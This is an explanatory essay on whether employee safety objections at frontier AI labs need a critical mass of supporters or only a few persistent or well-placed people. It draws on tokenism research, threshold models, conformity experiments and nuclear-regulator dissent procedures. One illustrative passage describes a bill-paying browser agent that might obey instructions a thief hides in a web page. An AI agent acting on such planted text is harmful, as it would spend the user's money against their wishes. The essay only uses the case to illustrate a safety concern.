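# Whether safety dissent inside AI labs needs critical mass or only presence

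## What safety dissent is and how to tell whether it was heard

Safety dissent in an AI company is an employee's objection, on safety grounds, to something the company does or plans to do. An engineer who tells her director that a new model is too dangerous to release is dissenting, and so are several hundred colleagues who sign a letter about it. People inside and outside these companies disagree about what gives such objections force. Some think a company starts to listen once enough of its staff share a worry, while others think one or two stubborn or well-placed people are enough.

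### The companies and their decisions

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. California's frontier AI law covers a roughly similar group. It focuses on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

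Most people who work at a frontier lab do not work on safety. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the registration filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Researchers and engineers design and train the models, other staff handle security, law and public policy, and a growing number work in sales. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related roles grew within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised jobs and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

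Safety staff are few, but estimates of their number vary widely. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of about 373 safety staff across four labs, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 of them at OpenAI, according to a summary of the column by the website Mentat. A table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers only technical safety research, lists 15 full-time posts at OpenAI. Most of that thirteenfold gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. Neither figure counts people with safety concerns, since employees in other roles may have them and safety staff may not.

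Decisions that are hard to reverse draw the sharpest objections. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists several: approving an expensive pre-training run (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), scaling up experiments, using a model inside the company, releasing it to the public, and loosening the oversight of AI agents. As of November 2026, senior people still made these decisions, even though AI agents did much of the research, so a dissenter still has a human to persuade.

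Release is the most familiar of these decisions, but staff have begun to object earlier in the process. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Keeping a model in-house doesn't satisfy the employees who want training to stop, though it does satisfy those who object only to release.

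Employees also object to company decisions that aren't about a particular model, such as how the company lobbies on AI regulation or whether it takes military contracts. Whether these objections count as safety dissent depends on the reasons behind them. Two employees may well sign the same letter against a military contract, one because she thinks the model is too unreliable to help choose targets, which is a safety objection, and the other because he thinks it wrong to work for any army, which is a moral one.

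### Where assigned work ends and dissent begins

Much of what looks like dissent from outside a lab is routine work. Labs pay people to probe models for dangerous abilities and report what they find, and a tester who reports a failed test has not disagreed with anyone. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* similarly defines a "covered employee" by job duties, covering employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition includes these employees whether or not they object to anything, and excludes a salesperson who is worried about safety.

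The hard case is a tester whose routine result leads her to oppose a release. Suppose she runs a scheduled test of whether a new model will help a novice make a pathogen more dangerous, and the model helps more than the company's limit allows. If she files the result and the company's rules halt the release, she has not dissented, because she and the company agree. But suppose her managers propose to release the model anyway, with a filter that blocks the worst requests. She has seen people get around such filters, and she tells her managers not to go ahead. She is then dissenting, even if every fact she relies on came from her assigned work.

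The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has long had to deal with people in her position. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes the agency's two formal routes for disagreement. A "non-concurrence" comes from someone who helped to write or review a draft and will not agree to it, while a "differing professional opinion" challenges a position the agency has already taken. The first route exists because the person assigned to the work is often best placed to object. Dismissing every tester's objection as "just her job" would remove the best-informed dissenters from the evidence. Counting every failed test as dissent would be worse, because any lab with a testing programme would then seem full of successful dissenters.

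Dissent also needs a lower limit, or every grumble would qualify. NASA sets one in its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. A remark like "I would prefer…" does not count, and the person who objects must tell the decision maker that the objection is a formal dissent. The first part of that rule works well for AI companies, but the second is too strict for them because it would exclude a blunt objection that someone made in a meeting but never labelled as dissent.

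Dissent also does not require that anyone has broken a law or a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may violate no existing law. Under a clause of OpenAI's safety framework that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company implements it. An employee who thinks the framework itself is too lax is also dissenting, but the clause does not obviously cover her.

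### Four stages: held, voiced, heard, acted on

The tester's objection to the filter can reach four stages, and it can stop at any of them.

At first she only holds the concern. She thinks the filter will fail but has told nobody who could do anything about it. Complaining to a friend over lunch doesn't change that. She may fear for her next promotion, or assume that somebody senior has already raised the point. If she stays silent, the people deciding on the release will assume the testers are content.

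She voices the concern when she raises it with people at work who could act on it, for example in a message to her manager. Researchers often use "voice" more broadly. In *Voice is not enough*, Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition that allows for targets "inside or outside the organization", which would include a newspaper. The narrower sense is more useful for AI companies, because a public statement pressures executives differently from an argument in a meeting.

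Many concerns reach a manager but never reach the people who decide. For *Overcoming walls and voids*, Kerrissey, Satterstrom and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses and nurse managers at four American hospitals about what helped them feel heard and what prevented it. According to Psych Safety's summary, some concerns hit "walls", such as a flat dismissal or an empty promise. Others fell into "voids", where a manager welcomed the idea but it then stalled because nobody was responsible for it. The tester's concern could easily fall into a void if her manager thanks her and adds a line to the ninth page of a document that the executives skim.

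Her concern counts as heard when the people making the decision consider it, even if they don't act on it. California now requires frontier developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports about catastrophic risks, with quarterly summaries to officers and directors (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). But a director can receive a summary without reading it, so delivery alone doesn't show that a concern was heard. The NRC (2023) directive on differing professional opinions comes closer to a usable test. It requires that a panel of employees who know the subject review the objection, and that the person who raised it get a decision with reasons. In a lab, signs that a concern was heard would be a written reply that answers the argument, minutes that record a discussion of it, or a follow-up question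 to the tester.

Whether dissenters feel heard is weaker evidence of whether they were. One leader in a study of Australian veterinary clinics, *No news may not be good news*, described trying to make staff feel listened to "even if the answer is pretty much no". That may be good management, but it may also leave people feeling heard when nobody weighed what they said. Dissenters can also feel ignored when their views were weighed, as when executives argue over a memo for an hour and never tell its author. Even satisfied dissenters may distinguish being heard from being fully considered. When the NRC (2014) surveyed employees who had filed differing professional opinions, all nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said it had fully considered them.

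When people ask whether dissent works, they usually mean the last stage, where a concern is acted on. A concern is acted on when it helps cause a change in the decision, even a small one. Holding the release back for three weeks to attack the filter, as the tester proposed, would count, but holding it back because of a chip shortage would not. This standard is deliberately looser than requiring that the change would not have happened without the concern. If five testers made the same objection and any four would have been enough to persuade the executives, the stricter standard would credit none of them, because the decision would have changed without any one of the five.

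Some writing on employee voice merges the last two stages. *Thanks for Your Recognition, Boss!* defines "voice endorsement" as both a supervisor's appreciation of an idea and the steps taken to put it into practice. Merging the stages would obscure whether safety dissent was heard. Dissenters are sometimes wrong, and executives who examine an objection carefully and reject it for a good reason have done what anyone could ask of them.

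Whether dissent appears to have been heard can depend on when a researcher checks. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno) followed a healthcare team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more power. Most were rejected at first, but 49 that seemed to have failed were put into practice 41 to 74 weeks later because colleagues revived them, in some cases after the person who first raised the idea had left the team. A researcher who checked after a month would have counted nearly all of those 49 as failures. This is only partly encouraging for AI companies. Unlike an idea for running a clinic, which can wait a year, an objection to releasing a particular model is worth little after the release, except as an argument about the next model.

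### Counting the people who agree

Presence means that at least one person in the company, team or meeting has safety concerns. Critical mass is a number or share of like-minded people above which a minority's influence rises sharply. The idea owes much to research on tokenism, the treatment of a small minority's members as representatives of a type. Decision authority is the formal right to make, block or delay a decision.

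Whether dissenters are present, and whether they have critical mass, depends on which group is counted. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and 250 of them, or 5%, think the next release is unsafe. On the 12-person team that tested the model, nine people, or 75%, may hold that view. If the eight seats in the meeting that decides on the release were filled by lottery, the chance that no worried employee got one would be 0.95^8, or about 66%. In practice, the head of safety may have a seat by right, and the others may have been chosen for qualities that go with optimism about the product. The same lab can therefore have a large majority of dissenters on one team and none in the meeting that decides. A claim that dissent needs a quarter or a third of "the staff" means little unless it specifies the group.

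Four answers compete to explain when a safety objection gets heard and acted on:

- **Numbers:** decision makers take a concern seriously once enough people in the relevant group share it that they can no longer put it down to one person's temperament.
- **A few persistent people:** one respected or very consistent dissenter can change a majority's mind without ever ceasing to be in a small minority.
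- **Authority:** what counts is whether someone who shares the concern holds the right to make, block or delay the decision.
- **The power to leave:** executives listen because they would lose people whom they cannot easily replace, or because of what those people might say in public on the way out.

These can work together, so they are hard to separate in practice. A letter with fifty signatures may change a chief executive's decision because fifty people agree or because they might resign.

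### What outsiders can see

Evidence on AI companies comes mostly from resignations, open letters and leaks, which are a skewed sample. Open letters are written to attract attention, and employees who resign in protest have a grievance and often an audience. A tester whose manager agrees with her and orders another week of testing has no reason to tell a reporter, and is probably bound by confidentiality.

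Suppose that employees voice 100 objections and 40 of them change a decision, but only one of those 40 successes becomes public, along with ten of the 60 failures. An outsider then sees one success in eleven cases and estimates a success rate of 9%, when the true rate is 40%. In general, the odds of success among public cases equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of a success's chance of becoming public to a failure's. Nobody knows that ratio for any frontier lab.

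The nuclear regulator publishes more about its internal disagreements than most organisations do, but much of that disagreement still goes unseen. Its staff filed 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years, while the agency made hundreds if not thousands of decisions each year. By March 2026 staff were using the two formal routes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency said in 2014 that an informal conversation settles the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but Harrison reported in 2018 that the number of views resolved in the normal course of work was "not measurable", so the agency had no count to support the claim. A low number of formal dissents could mean that staff resolve disagreements early or that they don't raise them.

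Asking the dissenters does not solve the problem, because the survey that produced the nine satisfied replies covered only the 12 filers who still worked at the agency and missed anyone who had left in disgust. In a different internal survey, about the non-concurrence process, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting (Government Executive, *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 2014).

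Companies sometimes publicise their own restraint, but their statements rarely identify a cause. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. An employee may have objected and won, or the security team may have been doing its assigned work when the schedule slipped. Objections to internal use of models are even harder to trace because, according to a California Assembly bill analysis, developers give the state's emergency services office only summaries of their risk assessments for such use, and those summaries stay confidential.

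Disasters also bias the record of how often dissenters were right. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* says the agency's experience includes mishaps and tragedies in which people had technically sound objections that never reached the decision makers. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a crash, but nobody looks for mistaken ones after a safe flight, so the dissenters people remember seem wiser than dissenters as a group.

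These problems do not affect the four answers equally. Letters make the number of dissenters visible, and resignations make their power to leave visible. Both tend to come after quieter attempts have failed. A word from a trusted colleague, or a delay ordered by an executive who already shared the worry, usually leaves no public trace, so counting known cases understates what a few people or a sympathetic decision maker can do.

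## The case for critical mass

People who think dissent needs critical mass argue that any lone objector is in a weak position, however brave she is and however good her arguments are. They say that the majority discounts what someone in a small minority says, and that others who agree with her keep quiet while she is the only one speaking. The first claim comes from a study of saleswomen. The second comes from models of riots and revolutions, and it could be true even if the saleswomen's troubles had some other cause.

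### The lone saleswoman and the lone safety researcher

In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a large American industrial company, where she observed and interviewed members of a sales team that had only recently begun to take in women, according to Talking About Organizations' *Tokenism*. In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (Kanter, 1977), she attributed much of the women's experience to their small numbers. "It was rarity and scarcity, rather than femaleness per se", she wrote, as quoted in Lynn Zimmer's *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (Zimmer, 1988). Kanter therefore wrote about "dominants" and "tokens" instead of men and women, and she expected a lone man among women or a few foreigners among natives to have much the same experience. If she was right, a lone safety researcher among product engineers might have a similar experience.

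Kanter sorted groups into four types by the smaller subgroup's share of the members. The third column below applies her proportions to a product team of 20.

| Type of group | Minority's share | Minority members in a team of 20 | What Kanter expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0 | One culture dominates |
| Skewed | Up to about 15% | 1 to 3 | The few become tokens |
| Tilted | About 15% to 40% | 4 to 7 | The minority can form alliances and begin to influence the group's culture |
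| Balanced | About 40% to 50% | 8 to 10 | Outcomes depend more on other structural and personal factors |

Kanter's boundaries are rough. The political scientist Drude Dahlerup (1988), in *From a Small to a Large Minority Women in Scandinavian Politics*, points out that Kanter's text gives 65:35 as an example of a tilted group, while her figure shows a range from about 15% to 40%.

Suppose the team of 20 is building an AI agent that pays bills through a user's web browser. One member, a safety researcher, thinks the agent will obey instructions a thief has hidden in a web page. Kanter described three ways dominants misperceive a token, and each could weaken this researcher's objection.

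Kanter called the first of these visibility. Tokens attract more than their share of attention, which puts them under pressure to perform. The team remembers the week the researcher raised an alarm over a harmless bug, but not which of the 19 engineers misjudged the last deadline. Zimmer reports that Kanter's tokens tended to respond by overachieving or underachieving. The researcher might spend ten days building a demonstration nobody can dispute, by which time the launch date is fixed, or she might raise only the problems she is certain of, and in both cases the team gets fewer warnings and gets them later.

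Kanter's second effect was polarisation, in which dominants exaggerate how much a token differs from them and mark the group's boundaries more sharply. The researcher wants the agent to ask the user before each payment, and the engineers want it to ask only above $100. This small disagreement can easily turn into one between people who ship products and people who never would. The frank discussion then moves to a chat group that she isn't in. She can accept being an outsider or try to get back in by joining the jokes about the "doomers" on the safety team. Dahlerup notes that Kanter saw tokens distance themselves from others of their kind in this way, which left them unable to form alliances. Adding a second safety researcher may therefore achieve little if each is trying to prove that she isn't like the other.

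The third effect was assimilation, in which dominants distort their view of a token to fit a stereotype and so trap her in a role. The women Kanter studied were often cast as the mother, the pet, the seductress or the iron maiden. A lab could easily have its own versions, such as the prophet of doom or the team's conscience. The researcher's objection concerns a failure rate that anyone on the team could measure, but her colleagues dismiss it as "what safety people say" and nobody measures it.

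Most of this should ease with seven such people on the team instead of one. They would disagree among themselves, so no single stereotype would fit, and a mistake by one would not discredit the rest. Dahlerup observed that stereotyping declined in Nordic politics as many different types of women took office. But she also reports that one Swedish local politician thought she had done better as the only woman on her council. The men treated her as the expert on women's issues and gave her the committee seats she wanted. That ended when a second woman arrived, partly because the two had very different opinions. A lone safety researcher may likewise be treated as the expert until a second one disagrees about how serious a risk is.

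### How "critical mass" entered politics

Kanter herself described a gradual change and never used the term "critical mass". The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of material needed to start a chain reaction. By the 1980s women politicians were using it to answer critics who asked why they had changed so little. They said they needed about 30% of the seats before anyone could expect them to change much.

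The Nordic countries were the obvious place to look for a critical mass, because women there already held between a quarter and a third of the seats in parliaments and local councils. Dahlerup drew on interviews with 28 women politicians and on surveys of parties and their women's organisations. She found no turning point at 30% or anywhere else, and wrote that "human beings do not act automatically like particles". Open resistance to women politicians had faded as their numbers grew, but attitudes outside politics had changed over the same years, and she could not separate the two effects. Only the social climate of political life seemed to change almost automatically as the minority grew.

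Dahlerup proposed looking instead for "critical acts", which considerably change the minority's position and lead to further changes. Her examples include the quotas that Norway's Labour Party adopted for its internal bodies in 1981 and for its candidate lists in 1983. After the 1985 election, women made up 42% of the party's members of parliament. In a lab, a comparable act might be winning a rule that no product launches until a safety researcher has received a written answer to her objections. That rule would still apply after the people who won it had left. Dahlerup still thought numbers mattered, because a large minority could assemble a majority for quotas much more easily than a small one.

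The 30% figure stayed in use despite her doubts. In *Do Women Represent Women?* (Grey, Tremblay and Dahlerup, 2006), she complained that people still said research had established it, and noted that 30% had become the most common quota for election candidates. In *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation*, Childs and Krook (2008) concluded that later scholars had often misinterpreted her work and Kanter's.

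In the 2006 debate, Grey suggested that different aims may need different numbers, perhaps 15% of seats to change what a parliament discusses and 40% to change what it enacts. Dahlerup argued that a minority's size matters more for whether its members can do their work as they wish than for the policies that result. In an AI lab, this would mean that numbers help more with getting a concern heard than with getting it acted on. The gap may be even wider in a lab than in a parliament, because each additional member brings a parliamentary minority closer to a majority, while executives don't usually put a release to a staff vote.

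### Why one person can start or stop a cascade

Kanter took the size of the minority as given. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) asked how many people will join in when each is watching the others. He gave every person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many others make it. For instance, he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones.

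Suppose that 100 employees of a lab are deciding whether to sign a letter against a release. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must sign first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

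If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person signs, nobody else is willing to be second, and the letter stops at one name. Yet the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe one of his crowds as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

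The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops once F(r) = r, when everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

The rule also gives "critical mass" an exact meaning. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only a handful join while the curve is narrow, but once its standard deviation (the spread of thresholds around the average) passes about 12.2, the final number jumps from about six to nearly 100. Just below that point, a cascade will not start by itself, but a large enough group acting together can start one. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person ends up objecting, but if the 15 or so people most willing to object did so at once, nearly everyone else would follow.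 With a standard deviation of 12, about nine would be enough. Critical mass in this model is real and sharp, but its size depends on how willingness varies within a particular staff, so a figure such as 30% could not be carried over from one lab to another.

Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain one starter but nobody willing to go second. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, even though all come from the same population. Two labs with equally worried staff could likewise differ because of chance rather than culture.

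Who knows whom also affects whether people join. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a crowd of 100 once half of them have, and 48 have joined so far. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Similarly, 15 signatures from an employee's own floor may influence her more than 30 from an office abroad.

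In the model, a stalled letter can be revived if an organiser whom everyone trusts collects names in confidence and publishes them only when there are 50. In the group where the letter stopped at one name, the 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less can now sign safely, because each will appear beside at least 49 others. Once the letter comes out, the person with threshold 50 adds her name and the rest follow, even though nobody has become braver or more worried about the release.

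All this explains how many people voice a concern, but not why an executive would give way to 100 signatures. For that, a supporter of critical mass needs another reason, such as Kanter's account of how majorities treat small minorities or the damage that 100 resignations would do.

### Opinions that people hide

Granovetter's employees can at least see who has signed, but people may also misrepresent what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. A government that seems secure may then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to the fall of the East European regimes. He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their hostility, had misled everyone,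 including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

If a chief executive asks a packed hall whether anyone has doubts about a release and two people raise their hands, the executive may sincerely conclude that the staff are content. The worried employees who kept their hands down conclude that they are nearly alone. If 20 of them learned at the same time how many colleagues shared their doubts, more of them could speak up at the next meeting.

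Kuran's account is hard to apply to a particular company, because contented staff and frightened staff look the same from outside. A safety campaigner therefore cannot treat silence as a sign of hidden agreement, and should not expect sudden reversals often. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's model with computer simulations, describes revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. A lab's managers would learn more from an anonymous survey than from either theory, provided that employees believed it was anonymous.

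Kanter's findings about saleswomen are also harder to apply to safety dissenters because opinions can be hidden. Colleagues could see who the women were in her study, but they can't tell that an engineer doubts a release until he says so. Safety researchers fall somewhere in between, since their job title leads colleagues to expect a certain opinion whether or not they hold it.

Because people can hide an opinion, a minority may look much smaller than it is. Suppose that seven of the 20 people on the browser team, including the researcher, worry about hidden instructions. At 35%, they fall within Kanter's tilted range. But if only the researcher speaks, the team behaves like a skewed group with a single token, and some of the colleagues rolling their eyes at her privately agree with her. She needs the other six to speak, which may be easier than hiring six more people who share her worry.

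People can also adopt an opinion. Kanter's company could raise the number of saleswomen only by recruiting them, whereas the safety researcher can move her team from skewed to tilted by persuading three engineers. That makes a critical mass of dissenters easier to build but its effect harder to prove. If a concern spreads to a third of the staff and the executives then delay the release, they may have been responding to the number of dissenters. Or the same good argument may have persuaded the staff and the executives separately, in which case the size of the minority reflected the argument's strength and did not itself affect the decision.

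Safety dissenters can also leave the minority by dropping their opinion. A saleswoman under pressure could work harder, withdraw or quit, but she could not stop being a woman. A safety researcher who is tired of always warning of disaster can decide that the risk was never so serious, or say that she has, so a lab's minority can disappear even if nobody resigns.

### Numbers or status?

The best-known objection to Kanter is that she attributed the effects of status to numbers. Zimmer noted that Kanter studied one company where women in senior jobs were always a small minority, so she could not compare them with women in more balanced groups. Her evidence could not separate the effects of being in a small minority from the effects of being a woman in a sexist workplace.

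Men in mostly female occupations did well despite being few. In figures that Zimmer cites, men made up 15% of elementary school teachers but 79% of principals, and only about 1% of nurses but a heavily disproportionate share of nursing directors. Growing numbers did not always help women. One study of the car industry found that sexual harassment became more frequent and more severe as women's numbers came closer to men's. The psychologist Janice Yoder raised the same objection in 1991, arguing that the harms Kanter described affected only women in jobs that people considered unsuitable for them, and that a surge in a low-status group's numbers can provoke a backlash from the majority.

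If Zimmer and Yoder are right, hiring more safety researchers could make their position worse. One researcher on a product team doesn't threaten the launch date, but eight may look like a faction that could stop the launch. Grey and colleagues report a similar effect in New Zealand's parliament. When women held about 30% of the seats, statements hostile to feminism increased, particularly from male politicians, and women members then became less willing to say that they spoke for women.

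Kanter's defenders have some evidence. Zimmer describes a comparison of two law schools, one with 20% women and the other with 33%. Women at the first school got lower grades than the men, spoke less in class and thought more about quitting. But that school was also the elite one, which might explain the difference. A long-running study found that women in law attracted less attention and less opposition from men as their numbers grew over 20 years. Later tests give weaker support. *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) compared university groups in which women were a small minority with groups in which they were a larger minority, and found that proportions made a difference in only one respect.

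The best reply to Zimmer is that status and numbers work together. A study of schoolteachers that she cites found that being few harmed women and ethnic minorities in groups of higher-status colleagues, but did not harm high-status people in lower-status groups. On that evidence, rarity harms people of low status, and Kanter was wrong only in thinking that it harms everyone. This account seems to fit the record better than one based on numbers or status alone. The value of numbers to safety dissenters therefore depends on their standing. A lone safety researcher is probably in the saleswoman's position, and badly needs others like her, if managers win promotion for shipping products. She may be closer to the male nurse if the founders regard safety research as the most admirable work in the lab.

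The criticism does little to weaken Granovetter's and Kuran's models, because they are about how many people will object, not how a majority treats those who do. Status still matters, since a signature from someone everybody respects may count as much as several ordinary ones.

People can also earn standing through their own work. *Majority and Token Minority Group Relationships* (Fairhurst and Snavely, 1983) argued that tokens and majorities respond to each other differently when a token has other sources of status and power. A researcher who invented the training method the product relies on is as outnumbered on her team as a new graduate with the same worries, but her colleagues have much stronger reasons to listen to her.

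## The case that a few people are enough

A dissenter may not need a third of her colleagues behind her, even if much of what Kanter wrote about tokens is right. On this view, a small minority can move a group if its members keep to one clear position, or if they have a reputation or a post that makes others listen. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which one or two people disagreed with a small group, and from cases where politicians changed a policy that few others were working on.

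### What one ally does

The psychologist Solomon Asch had groups of seven to nine male students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one member of each group was a real subject. Asch had told the others to agree on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never gave it.

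When Asch gave the subject one truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of the earlier rate, or roughly 9%. Errors also fell to 9% in another version, where the partner chose a line that was further off than the majority's. The partner's disagreement with the majority seems to have helped whether or not he was right. Likewise, an engineer who doubts a release may find it easier to speak up after a colleague has objected to it, even if she thinks the colleague's reason is silly.

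In Asch's experiments, the first ally removed about three-quarters of the errors, and all further allies together could have removed only the remaining nine percentage points. This suggests that the majority's power did not come from its size. Adding opponents beyond three also made little difference. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. That levelling-off may not hold for other tasks, since Bond (2005) reviewed the research on group size and conformity and found it inconclusive. Still, Asch's results give a dissenter a strong reason to want one ally, but no obvious reason to wait for many more.

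The partner has to stay loyal. When he joined the majority after six rounds, the subject's errors rose to about as high as those of subjects who never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean.

The majority in Asch's experiments were actors giving scripted answers, so the experiments tested whether a dissenter would keep saying what she thought, but not whether the majority would listen to her.

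### Two people who called blue slides green

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's design by putting the confederates in the minority. Each group had four real subjects and two confederates, and all six had just passed a colour vision test. They looked at blue slides that differed only in brightness. The confederates called the slides green every time in some groups, and two-thirds of the time in others.

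The table shows how often the real subjects said "green", as reported in *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016). It includes a 1976 follow-up that also tested four confederates against two subjects.

| Confederates | Consistent | Inconsistent | No confederates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six (1969) | 8.42% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Two of six (1976) | 10.07% | 0.75% | 1.22% |
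| Four of six (1976) | 40.16% | 12.07% | 1.22% |

The consistent pair changed about one answer in twelve, which is a small effect, and a consistent majority changed four times as many. But an inconsistent majority changed hardly more than the consistent pair, despite being twice its size.

A minority can be consistent without giving the same answer every time. In a later version of the experiment, the confederates said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. They drew more "green" answers from subjects than a pair who always said "green", apparently because subjects could see a rule behind their answers. Likewise, the safety researcher on the browser team may persuade more people if she approves the launches that pass her tests and opposes those that fail than if she opposed every launch.

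A minority can also be too rigid. The psychologist Gabriel Mugny had people read texts from small political groups. Some groups said they were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on everything, while others were only "rather" in favour on some points. The more flexible groups generally won more open agreement. The browser researcher might therefore give way on whether the agent should ask before every payment, but hold firm on hidden instructions.

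### Agreement that people keep to themselves

Moscovici thought that majorities and minorities change people in different ways. A majority produces compliance, in which people say what the others say without changing their minds. A consistent minority produces conversion, in which people change their minds but may not admit it. He argued that people who disagree with a majority worry about how they look, while people who face a consistent minority re-examine the question to see what the minority might have noticed.

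He had some evidence. After the slides, the subjects in the 1969 experiment judged colours that shifted gradually from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent pair began to say "green" sooner than people who had heard no pair.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tried a more ambitious test, but later work cast doubt on its result. Someone who stares at blue and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, while green leaves a red-purple one. The study reported that when a confederate who appeared to speak for a minority called a blue slide green, subjects' afterimages shifted towards red-purple, as if they had really seen green. One team that repeated the experiment found the same shift with a majority, and another found it only among subjects who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later pointed out that the original slide contained a good deal of green light,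 so anyone who looked harder would see more green. With a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way. The confederate had probably made people pay attention without converting them, which is still useful to a dissenter, who often wants people to take a second look.

*Minority Influence* (Wood et al., 1994) pooled 97 experiments. Minorities had the most effect on measures that were private and only indirectly related to what they had argued. For example, someone who hears a minority blame corporations for pollution might not agree, but might become less willing to blame individuals. Minorities had more influence when people saw them as especially consistent, as Moscovici had predicted. Contrary to his prediction, majorities also changed private opinions. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool et al., 1996) later summarized direct agreement with minorities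 as small to moderate. Majorities won more direct agreement, but the two had equal influence on indirect measures.

In that summary, people asked directly were no more willing to agree with a minority in private than in front of it. They seem to have avoided siding with a deviant group even in their own minds. If so, a company's secret ballot on a release would reveal few people whom the dissenters had persuaded, though it might still reveal people who were already worried.

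People also held back from agreeing openly with minorities they regarded as odd, but not with a minority described only as a percentage of the population. Wood and colleagues then ran an experiment with people who disliked a minority group and wanted to be unlike it. When these people learned that the group shared their opinion, they moved away from that opinion. An engineer who has doubts about a release might similarly drop them on learning that "the doomers" have them too. On this evidence, three dissenters from different teams may be more persuasive than three from the safety team.

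### Sincere objectors and appointed ones

A minority can also be useful without winning anyone over. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues that dissent makes people think more broadly about a problem even when the dissenter is wrong. Many organisations try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever their own view. Nemeth describes her two tests of this practice in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

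In the first study, groups of four discussed by computer how much to award in a personal injury case. All the real subjects favoured a low sum, but in some groups one member appeared to want a high one. Either she seemed sincere or the others could see that she had been told to play devil's advocate, and her messages were identical in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

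The second experiment used a management problem and counted the solutions people thought of afterwards. This time, some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, but knowing this made no difference. Only a dissenter who objected without being asked led people to produce more and better solutions.

This is awkward for labs, which employ people to look for problems. If an assignment to object cancels the effect of a sincere objection, a lab that sets up a review team may be giving everyone else a reason to discount the team's objections. But a safety researcher differs from Nemeth's devil's advocate in two ways. Her job gives her test results that nobody else has, whereas Nemeth kept the arguments the same for sincere and assigned dissenters. She can also change her mind. Nemeth suspects that people dismiss a devil's advocate partly because they can't persuade someone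 who is playing a part, but a reviewer who sometimes approves a release is plainly open to persuasion.

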